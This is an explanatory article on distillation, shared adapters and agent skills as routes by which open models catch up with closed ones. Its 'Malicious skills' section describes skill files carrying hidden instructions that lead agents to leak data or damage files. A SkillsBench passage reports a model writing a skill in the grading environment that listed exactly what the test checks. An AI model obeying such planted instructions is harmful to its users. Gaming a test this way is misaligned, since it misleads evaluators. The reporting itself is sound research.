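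If the figures are about right, starting from Kimi saved Cursor a quarter of the compute for Composer 2 and 15% for Composer 2.5. The full benefit was larger, because Cursor also avoided designing a trillion-weight model, collecting general training data for it and risking a failed run. But most of the improvement over Kimi probably came from Cursor's extra training.

One of Cursor's smaller experiments supports this. The team gave copies of a 30-billion-weight Qwen model three different amounts of further pre-training on code, then the same reinforcement learning. Copies that were better at predicting code before reinforcement learning earned more reward by the end of it. Reinforcement learning also increased the share of problems that Composer 2 solved at least once in several attempts. This is some evidence against the view that fine-tuning only brings out abilities the base model already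 has, at least when a company spends this much on it.

The report claims that successive Composer versions show "compounding gains", but there are too few scores to establish that. The second gain was larger than the first on CursorBench, where Composer 1, 1.5 and 2 scored 38.0%, 44.2% and 61.3%, but slightly smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual.

INTELLECT-3 depended more on shared parts. Its base model, practice problems and many of its worked answers were public, so a hobbyist could download them too, but wouldn't have 512 processors to train on for two months. Senghaas and colleagues report that scores were still rising when they stopped training, which suggests that compute limited the result more than any shortage of shared material did.

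Prime Intellect also gave back much more than Cursor. It released its weights, training code and practice tasks. Cursor published its methods and some low-level training code, but it sells Composer through its own editor and hasn't disclosed the extra training data. Other developers can therefore build on INTELLECT-3 but not on Composer. Cursor also didn't mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and admitted the omission after others had identified the base model. The use was authorised, according to a Moonshot statement reproduced by Willison (2026).

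Cursor soon moved away from open base models. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that the company was training its next model from scratch, with ten to twenty times as much compute as its earlier ones. Cursor was working with SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX. In July, *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) reported that their first joint model was about to launch. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. According to Cursor (2026), the purchase gave it access to the world's largest fleet of AI processors.

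## How much capability passes from a frontier model through its outputs?

INTELLECT-3's training started with worked answers that DeepSeek's R1 had written. This is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Unlike a merge or an adapter, it doesn't require the teacher's weights, and the two models can have different architectures. Anyone who can buy answers from a closed model can therefore try to copy some of its abilities.

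### How distillation works

A typical project has four steps:

1. Collect prompts, such as maths problems, programming tasks or ordinary users' questions.
2. Have the teacher answer each prompt, often several times, and save its reasoning if that is visible.
3. Filter the answers, for example by throwing out wrong or garbled ones and keeping a varied mix.
4. Train the student to predict the remaining text token by token, as in any other fine-tuning.

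The idea of training one network to imitate another predates chatbots. AI Engineer traces it to 1992, when Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one network to reproduce another's internal state. In 2006, Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil trained compact networks on labels from a group of larger ones. In 2015, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained student models to match a teacher model's probabilities, and in 2016, Kim and Rush trained translation models on a teacher's complete translations.

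Probabilities contain much more information than text. Suppose a teacher is about to continue the sentence "The child has a", and it gives "cold" a probability of 60%, "fever" 30% and "rash" 10%. A student that sees all three numbers minimises

loss = −(0.6 log q_cold + 0.3 log q_fever + 0.1 log q_rash)

where each q is the student's own probability. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A student that sees only text gets a single word, perhaps "cold", and minimises −log q_cold, which pushes it towards certainty. Over many samples the two losses have the same average, but it takes about 100 samples to estimate a 60% probability to within 5 points. In a long answer, the same context almost never comes up twice.

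Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all these probabilities, so outsiders can't use the 2015 technique on those models. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, points this out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and adds that what people now call distillation is really training on synthetic data. With an open-weight teacher, anyone can compute every probability.

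### Alpaca, Vicuna and the copying of style

Stanford's Alpaca, the LLaMA fine-tune of March 2023, showed how cheap the text-only version could be. Its makers started with 175 tasks written by people and had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, produce 52,000 instructions with answers. The data cost less than $500, and training the 7-billion-weight LLaMA on them cost less than $100. In the team's own blind comparison, Alpaca beat the OpenAI model 90 times and lost 89 times. Within weeks, Vicuna's developers spent around $300 training the 13-billion-weight LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Sernau's memo cited the high rating GPT-4 gave Vicuna.

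Arnav Gudibande and colleagues checked such results in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (May 2023) and found that the imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and programming, more imitation data helped little or not at all, while a larger base model did help. On factual questions that people had typed into Google, the 13-billion-weight LLaMA scored 20% before imitation training and 15% afterwards, compared with 31% for ChatGPT.

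In the same paper, that LLaMA model's score rose to 27% after it was trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test. So imitation could already transfer a narrow skill in 2023, though training on a broad collection of chats did not make the model as capable as ChatGPT in general.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

In January 2025 DeepSeek used R1 to write about 800,000 worked solutions, including false starts and corrections. According to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026), DeepSeek filtered the solutions for correctness and readability, then fine-tuned four Qwen models and two Llama models on them without reinforcement learning. The same dataset improved both model families, which no adapter could have done.

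Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists the scores of R1 and the Qwen models distilled from it. The last row of the table, taken from DeepSeek's report, shows the 32-billion-weight Qwen base model after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no distillation.

| Model | AIME 2024, competition maths (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA, graduate science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
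| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |

Distillation beat reinforcement learning on the same base model by 25.6 points in competition maths and 7.1 in science. The distilled models came surprisingly close to R1, which has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Smaller models fell further behind on the harder tests. The 7-billion-weight model scored 95% as high as R1 on MATH but about 70% as high in competition maths and science, and the smallest model scored only nine points above random guessing in science.

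Several things had improved since Alpaca. The teacher's text now included the reasoning as well as the answer. Epoch AI puts the total at around 4 billion tokens (5,000 per solution), roughly 27 times the largest dataset in *The False Promise*. A program can check answers in maths and code, so DeepSeek could filter out mistakes, and the tests measured correctness instead of a judge's impression. The students were also much better to begin with. Meta had trained the LLaMA models on at most 1.4 trillion tokens, while Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion, including a lot of mathematics and code.

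### A thousand examples or a million?

The better base models may have mattered most. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 questions, along with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models, for a project called s1. They picked 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and trained Qwen2.5 32B on them in 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, one more correct answer out of 30, while training on 1,000 chosen at random gave 36.7%. As with the rank-1 adapters in reinforcement learning, so little data probably brought out ability the base model already had.

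OpenThoughts, a public project from the same year, found that more data still helps, at least for smaller models. After more than 1,000 controlled experiments, the project settled on a dataset of 1.2 million examples. A 7-billion-weight model trained on it scored 53% on AIME 2025 and 54% on GPQA. The project reported a 20.5-point lead over DeepSeek's distilled 7B model on GPQA, but the lead would be only about five points using DeepSeek's own figure in the table above.

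The team also found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B produced better students than R1 did, although it is smaller and scored lower on some of the tests. Removing answers that seemed wrong did not noticeably help. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tests this more directly by training some students only on solutions that reached the correct answer and others only on solutions that didn't. Both groups improved by similar amounts, and this held with a different teacher and on newer tests. Training on science questions also improved students at maths, whether or not the science answers were right.

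This suggests that students learn mainly how to work through a problem, for example by splitting it into parts and checking each step. But a solution with a wrong final answer may contain dozens of correct steps and one mistake, so the result doesn't show that content is irrelevant. Neither finding is much evidence about subjects where the student lacks the necessary facts, which is where imitation failed in 2023.

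A badly matched teacher can even make a student model worse. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes students whose performance fell after training on outputs from an 8-billion-weight Llama model. A little training on ordinary chat responses that the students had written before the decline usually restored their performance, so the post attributes the decline more to the unfamiliar format than to lost ability.

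### Distillation followed by reinforcement learning

Whether distillation beats reinforcement learning depends on the teacher. DeepSeek's comparison, with R1 as the teacher, favoured distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained models from several families on the same maths questions with each method, and reinforcement learning did better in almost every case. Their usual teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, far weaker than R1. They had the resources to try distillation followed by reinforcement learning only on models with up to 3 billion weights, where it beat either method alone.

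They attribute this to how each method changes the student's range of answers. Distillation makes the student more likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, while reinforcement learning makes it more likely to succeed on the first. Suppose a student solves a hard problem 1% of the time and makes 16 attempts during reinforcement learning. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 15%, so there is usually nothing to reward. If distillation raises the success rate to 10%, the chance becomes 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, so there is usually at least one success to reward.

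The two methods can also be combined. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt and the teacher grades each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it (Lu, *On-Policy Distillation*, 2025). Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that Alibaba used this for its smaller Qwen3 models, with better results than reinforcement learning at about a tenth of the processor time. It takes less time because the student gets feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole attempt. Nvidia used more than ten specialised teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The method needs the teacher's probabilities, so it works best inside a company or with an open-weight teacher.

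But in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), students that copied their teacher in this way improved quickly and then stalled, while a method that used the teacher only to refine the reinforcement-learning signal kept improving. DeepSeek's researchers expected this. Interconnects' *RL backlog* quotes them as saying that going beyond the existing limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

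### OpenAI's test of hidden reasoning

If reasoning is such good training data, hiding it should protect a closed model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all hide it and show users at most a summary. In November 2026 OpenAI published an internal test of how much difference this makes, described in its *Combatting adversarial distillation*. OpenAI trained copies of one pretrained student model on a teacher model's work. It trained one copy on what a user normally sees, which is final answers, reasoning summaries and the teacher's use of tools, and another on the exact reasoning as well. The tasks were in programming and defensive cybersecurity, according to Okdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

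After the first round of fine-tuning, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. Okdiario reports that after further reinforcement learning, this student stayed ahead only at the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that this is the inference budget, the computation a model may use while answering.

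OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking skills. That is fair for an attacker who can pay for the largest budget, but the advantage of training on exact reasoning did not hold in general. A student trained this way may have learned to think at greater length and so need more room to benefit, though this is only a guess. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

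Javaheri and colleagues found less benefit from hiding reasoning. After reinforcement learning, small students gained about as much from the information that closed models make visible as from full reasoning. They also tested a defence that alters a teacher's text to make it poor training material. It hurt a student at first, but the low and middle settings made almost no difference after the student's reinforcement learning. Even the low setting cut the teacher's performance by 10%, which is probably too much for a commercial product.

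### The accusations of 2026

The dispute began soon after R1's release, when Microsoft and OpenAI investigated whether DeepSeek had improperly taken OpenAI's data. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning, and Interconnects considered such copying extremely unlikely because users couldn't see the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 model. That argument is weaker now that researchers have recovered hidden reasoning from several companies' models.

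In February 2026, OpenAI renewed the charge in a memo to a US congressional committee. Just Security quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from American models and found ways around access restrictions. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi) and 13 million to MiniMax.

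Anthropic gave some of its reasons. Data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's activity matched the company's published product plans. MiniMax also redirected its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. These details are fairly specific, but Anthropic holds the account records, so outsiders largely have to trust its interpretation.

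Anthropic later accused Alibaba of running 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 fraudulent accounts in six weeks, CyberScoop reported. In September, three US agencies named six companies in an advisory and dated DeepSeek's activity to at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic also said that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports this claim and OpenAI's claim that it had counted 16,000 attempts to obtain hidden reasoning on 24 and 25 July.

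The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI tied a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but did not know whether everyone involved belonged to a single group. OpenAI also said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* suggests that the campaign may have helped Moonshot train Kimi K3. Most of the activity is unlikely to have contributed, because Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, more than a week before the activity peaked.

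Moonshot denied in July that it had used distillation to create K3. The best independent evidence comes from researchers in Tübingen and elsewhere, who asked several models 90 questions. As The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports, K3's reasoning on some prompts was strikingly similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, an American open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, did not show this similarity to Claude. The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". K3 might have picked up the same habits from other models' text or from conversations posted online.

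The most serious claim about recent models comes entirely from unnamed sources. In October The Information reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1-Flash had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. None of the three companies had immediately responded when Reuters covered the report in a story carried by The Indian Express.

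China's government rejects the accusations and has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI. At a meeting in July, its representatives called distillation an ordinary technique and offered to act if theft was proven, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*. Some distillation is done openly. A Reuters investigation summarised in the same article found a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 examples for training a Qwen model.

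American developers also train models on other models' outputs. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines Lab generated some of Inkling's early training data with Kimi K2.5 and other models. Kimi's weights are public, so this involved no fraudulent accounts.

### How much progress does distillation explain?

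Counting requests doesn't show how much they improved a model. In April, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times, noted that the three American companies had not yet provided evidence of how far Chinese innovation depends on distillation. The report's estimate that distillation costs the companies billions of dollars in annual profit came from an unnamed person describing US officials' findings.

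Lambert roughly estimates from Anthropic's February figures that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. He thinks that could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Olmo 3's post-training used about 20 billion tokens of examples. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible. At the same length per exchange, it would be 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, close to the 4 billion that transferred R1's reasoning to six smaller models, so the amount alone doesn't show that it was negligible. But DeepSeek spread those exchanges over several purposes, including grading other answers, and it already had a strong reasoning model of its own.

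Epoch AI estimates that, without distillation, the distilled Qwen models would have needed several times as much pre-training compute to reach their GPQA scores and more than a hundred times as much to reach their MATH scores. Across a broad set of skills, it guesses that distillation is equivalent to having a few times more compute, but probably not ten times. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind GLM) combined. If distillation makes a follower's compute go three times as far, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to about 3.3-fold. Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy, and some of it comes from companies distilling their own models, with far better access to the teacher than any rival has.

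Others put the effect lower. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data is an excellent way to start a reasoning model but far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026) agrees that distillation matters most at the start of post-training, especially when a developer enters a new field such as research-level physics. In reinforcement learning, the student model then has to learn from its own attempts, which a developer cannot get from a rival's model, and this part of training has grown. Lambert also thinks it unlikely that Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 was trained on outputs from Anthropic's Fable 5, because Fable 5 came out too late.

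These are informed opinions, mostly from people who build open models or sympathise with them, just as the accusations come from companies that compete with those models. Nobody has published a proper test, which would mean training the same large model twice, once with a rival's outputs and once without.

The closed companies' countermeasures may provide a rough test of how much followers need data from closed models. Anthropic said in October that new measures had cut the data harvested from Claude by about 90% to 99%. OpenAI says that in its own automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. If followers keep up with much less of this data, they didn't need it very badly. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, mainly for independent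 companies that lack the data and resources of large technology firms. The test will be imperfect, though, because developers can still buy logs of conversations between legitimate users and closed models.

### Can a student overtake its teacher?

A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1 as an example. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was for a time better than its larger model, Opus. He believes that good distillation from unreleased versions of Opus was a large part of the reason.

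Filtering helps explain this. Suppose a teacher solves each problem in a set half the time. If it makes eight attempts at each, it will get at least one right for 1 − 0.5⁸ of the problems, or 99.6%. A student trained only on the correct attempts learns from much better work than the teacher's average, provided someone can tell which attempts are correct. The teacher doesn't need to be large, either. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), a 7-billion-weight model trained to write useful explanations taught students, including some larger than itself, better than reasoning from far larger models did.

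Reinforcement learning can improve the student further. On AIME 2024, INTELLECT-3 scored 11 points higher than the first version of R1, though DeepSeek had updated R1 by then, so the fair margin is probably smaller. But INTELLECT-3 also had a strong base model and a lot of further training. When a student outperforms its teacher in every area, most of the extra ability must come from something other than the teacher's answers.

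For a developer that relies mainly on copying, the teacher sets the pace. If T(t) is the leader's capability at time t and L is the time needed to gain access, collect answers and train, the follower's capability is at best

F(t) = T(t − L)

Say the leader gains two points a month and better methods cut the follower's lag, L, from nine months to six. The follower jumps by six points, then goes back to gaining two a month. Distillation can therefore keep followers close behind, but faster copying alone doesn't let them keep gaining on the leader. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly describes distillation as a way for Chinese developers to follow more quickly despite a growing shortage of computing power.

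L can be short. MiniMax took a day to switch teacher models. OpenAI began releasing Astra only in September, so if The Information's sources are right, rivals were training models on its answers within about six weeks. The leader can lengthen L by keeping its best models for internal use or for selected customers. Lambert doubts that any leading company will entirely stop selling programmers access to its models, because that business is too important.

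Hobbyists and small laboratories depend much less on closed teacher models than they did in 2023. R1, QwQ and Kimi show their full reasoning, and anyone can download them and compute their output probabilities. With datasets such as OpenThoughts, developers don't even have to generate the answers themselves. An open teacher may itself have been trained on a closed model's outputs, in which case the copying happens in two stages, and each adds a delay.

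## Do shared tools and skills make open models more capable?

Merging, adapters and distillation change a model's weights. People also share tools and written instructions, which leave the weights unchanged. Because they don't depend on the internal units of one base model, they could keep accumulating even when people have to train new adapters from scratch for a new base model.

A language model only produces text, and an agent program (or "harness") acts on that text. The program gives the model a task, then runs the commands the model writes and sends back the results until the model stops. Examples include the open-source programs OpenHands and goose, as well as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

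Agent programs reach outside data and services through connectors. The main standard for these is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released as open source in November 2024, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says MCP will stay 'open, neutral, and community-driven'*. Connecting 20 programs to 500 tools could take 10,000 connectors without a standard, one for each pair, but only 520 implementations if each program and tool supports the same protocol. ERP Today's *Anthropic Set to Donate MCP to New Linux Foundation Agentic AI Foundation* reports that over 10,000 public servers offered tools through the protocol by December 2025. Anthropic then gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, and The Stack writes that eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each paid $350,000 for a say in its direction.

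The industry clearly wanted a common standard, but adoption figures don't show how much more capable the connected models are. The evidence about skills is better because researchers have tested the same models with and without them.

### How an agent uses a skill

An agent skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which contains a name, a short description and instructions. The folder may also hold code and reference documents. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains the format with the example of filling in a PDF form:

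1. When the agent starts, the program shows the model the name and description of every installed skill.
2. The user asks for help with a form. The description of the PDF skill fits, so the model runs a command to read its SKILL.md.
3. That file refers to two others. The model opens the one about forms and leaves the general reference file closed.
4. The folder includes a Python script that lists the fields in a PDF. The model runs it without reading either the script or the PDF, then fills in the form.

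Loading a skill in stages saves space in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A description takes about 100 tokens, and the full instructions should take fewer than 5,000. An agent with 100 skills therefore starts with about 10,000 tokens of descriptions instead of up to 500,000 tokens of instructions.

Unlike an adapter, a skill is ordinary text and code, so any model that can follow instructions and run commands can use it. Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025. Willison (2025) listed OpenCode, Cursor and goose among the programs promoted on the standard's homepage, and OpenAI's Codex joined them a day later.

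### Voyager's library in Minecraft

The idea of a growing skill library is older than this format. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent for Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and craft them into better tools. GPT-4 chose its own tasks and wrote a short program for each. When a program worked, the system saved it with a description. For each new task, the system showed GPT-4 the five most relevant saved programs, which it could build on.

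Compounding needs a mechanism like this, where each skill makes harder ones easier to write. Wang and colleagues claim that the agent's abilities do compound, but their results support a more modest claim, that the library mainly makes the agent faster. They put the agent in a new world and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, three times each. It completed all 12 attempts with its library and 11 without it. With the library, a golden sword took 18 rounds of prompting instead of 30, and a compass took 18 instead of 26.

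The library may have a larger effect over longer periods. In the original world, the agent without a library tended to stop discovering new items late in a run. It made a diamond tool in one of three runs with the library and in none without it, but that is too few runs to prove anything.

Voyager's skill library also helped a different agent program, AutoGPT. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts at the new tasks without the library and succeeded in 4 of 12 with it. Both programs used GPT-4, so the experiment didn't test whether skills can move between models.

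### Do agents reuse what they save?

A system with a library can improve without using it. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems with reported gains in mathematics. One of them, LEGO-Prover, saves lemmas, which are small proven results, for use in later proofs, and it had learned over 20,000. In the published logs of its successful proofs, exactly one lemma appeared word for word in a second proof. Even when lemmas were matched by name, to allow for rewording, only six appeared twice and none three times.

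The other system, TroVE, saves Python functions. When the researchers ran it on 3,201 test questions, it reused a saved function in a correct answer three times. In two of those cases, the function checked for prime numbers.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then tested both systems without reuse. LEGO-Prover solved one fewer problem when it could no longer share lemmas between problems, though this test covered only 12 problems. TroVE normally makes 15 attempts at each question and takes the most common answer. With the same 15 attempts but no reuse, its accuracy in number theory rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. The researchers therefore think the original gains came mostly from repeated attempts and correcting mistakes. In a follow-up paper, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si ask researchers to give the comparison system an equal computing budget.

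This is compatible with Voyager. Minecraft tasks share many steps, such as mining wood and making sticks, so old programs are often useful again. The researchers suspect that competition questions are too varied for such reuse, and that standard Python libraries already cover the parts they share.

### SkillsBench: skills written by people

Unlike both kinds of library, public agent skills let people write down knowledge that the model lacks. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps on 87 tasks in eight fields. Most of the tasks would take a specialist one to four hours. The study ran 18 combinations of model and agent program on every task, three times with suitable skills and three times without, and a script checked the results.

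The average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The same skill files helped models from eight companies, which is the best evidence that skills are portable.

One task was to find river stations at risk of flooding from US government data. Models without skills tried improvised statistics and succeeded 1.9% of the time. The skill named the standard method for such data, a distribution called Log-Pearson Type III, and gave the function calls for it. With the skill, success rose to 68.5%. The models had probably come across this distribution in training, but they didn't identify it as the right method for this task.

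The average gain of 16.6 points overstates what skills do for ordinary work. Li and colleagues looked for tasks that skills make much easier and rejected those where skills made no measurable difference. They also chose skills from the top quarter for quality. Even so, results were slightly worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. One reason was that a skill could prescribe an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked.

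Skills helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and least in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), probably because models already know more about the last two. But software tools, business and general development make up over half of the category labels on skill marketplaces, while research and three other small categories together make up less than 7%. The community could probably gain more from a few good skills written by natural scientists, such as hydrologists, than from many more about debugging.

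### Skills that models write for themselves

If models could write their own skills, a library could grow without human effort. Li and colleagues tested this with three of the combinations. One session of the agent studied a task and wrote skills for it, then a fresh session tried the task with only those skills. Success was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, whereas human-curated skills had raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. In an earlier version of the benchmark, summarised in *SoK* (2026), self-written skills lowered success by only 1.3 points.

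When the researchers inspected a small sample of runs with Codex and Gemini CLI (Google's agent program), they found that 10 of 12 never mentioned the skills the models had written for themselves. If those runs were typical, something in the set-up other than bad instructions must have caused most of the 11-point drop, because a file can't lower the score of an agent that never opens it.

The clearest success of a skill that a model wrote for itself was misleading. The model wrote the skill file inside the environment used for grading, and the file listed the exact components the test would check, so it helps only with that task.

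### What is in the public collections

Li and colleagues counted about 2.0 million public skills in April 2026, up from a 37,000-skill snapshot in January. They removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, so the number of distinct skills is lower.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, checked 138,133 distinct skill files and found at least one defect in 91.8% of them. That figure includes minor defects. One of the most common, in 44.3% of files, is a heading that repeats the skill's name. More seriously, 52.3% of files don't explain when to use the skill, even though the agent has to decide this from the description alone.

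Poor descriptions had a moderate effect in a search test that used simple keyword matching. Skills with sound descriptions came first in the results 88.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for those with faulty ones. A language model choosing among descriptions might do better or worse.

Zhang and colleagues also found that many skills came from a single project and still contained its file paths or assumed its operating system. One repository contributed 17,284 of the files. At least 14.4% of the skills showed signs that an AI had written them, and these had more safety and portability problems than the rest. Narrow tests don't reliably identify the good skills, because success on particular tasks may not show how well a skill works elsewhere (*Inside the Skill Market*, 2026).

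### Does a larger library keep helping?

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, repeated 84 of the SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. They built a collection of 34,198 public skills for agents to search. The table gives success rates for one closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, and two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Kimi K2.5 (%) | Qwen3.5 (%) |
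|---|---|---|---|
| Agent told to load all the right skills | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Right skills supplied, agent decides | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Right skills mixed with others | 43.5 | – | 33.7 |
| Agent searches, right skills in the collection | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Agent searches, right skills removed | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

The large gains clearly disappeared on tasks that nobody has written a skill for. The public collection added 3 points for Claude and slightly hurt the two open-weight models, but with 252 runs per condition, differences this small could be chance.

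Part of the loss came from agents choosing skills badly. Claude loaded all the right skills in 49% of runs when it had only those skills, and in 31% when others were mixed in. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites similar work by Song and others, in which agents with larger libraries failed both because they picked the wrong skills and because of the extra text. At 100 tokens each, the descriptions of 34,198 skills alone total 3.4 million tokens, so an agent has to search for the skills it needs.

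A simple calculation shows why adding more skills has limited value. Suppose a library has a suitable skill for 60% of tasks, the search finds it two times in three, and the agent then loads it half the time. The library helps with at most 0.6 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 20% of tasks. Writing a skill for every remaining task would raise this to only 33%, while perfect search and loading would raise it to 60% with no new skills. (The assumed rates for search and loading are close to what Liu and colleagues measured for Claude.)

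Adapting skills to the task helped somewhat. The agent first read the skills it had found, tried the task, and then rewrote the useful parts as a new skill. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of command-line work, this raised Claude from 57.7% to 65.5%, Kimi from 46.6% to 56.2% and Qwen from 44.7% to 49.1%. The agents without skills didn't get a practice attempt, so some of this gain may come from the extra computation, as happened with TroVE. On SkillsBench, rewriting raised Claude's score by 8.1 points when the collection included the right skills, but didn't help when they were missing.

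### Malicious skills

Agents tend to treat a skill's contents as instructions, so a stranger's skill can cause an agent to leak data or damage files. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Wang and others that found 620 malicious skills among 150,108 in public registries, or about 0.4%. Someone who installed 50 skills at random from that set would have a 19% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which attacks hidden in skill files succeeded up to 80% of the time.

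Anthropic advises people to install skills only from trusted sources and to read everything in the folder first. This is sensible, but it removes much of the benefit of a huge open collection. It also means a library needs maintainers, as Raffel's imaginary model project did.

### Do skills help open models more than closed ones?

To catch up, open models would have to gain more from the same skills than closed ones do. Li and colleagues don't compare open and closed models directly, but their results allow it:

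| Model | Agent program | No skills (%) | With skills (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 (open) | OpenHands | 32.7 | 58.4 | 25.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | OpenHands | 33.4 | 54.0 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | OpenHands | 26.9 | 50.1 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | OpenHands | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) | OpenHands | 42.1 | 53.1 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | OpenHands | 33.8 | 52.8 | 19.0 |
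| GPT-5.5 (closed) | Codex | 46.8 | 66.5 | 19.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) | Claude Code | 43.0 | 61.2 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 60.8 | 24.8 |

In OpenHands, the three open models gained an average of 23.2 points and the three closed ones 15.3. The gap between GPT-5.5 and the best open model fell from 18.1 points to 8.9. But the closed models gained an average of 20.9 points in their own companies' programs, so much of the difference in gains may come from how well each model works with OpenHands. Some of the rest may arise because weaker models have more to learn from good instructions.

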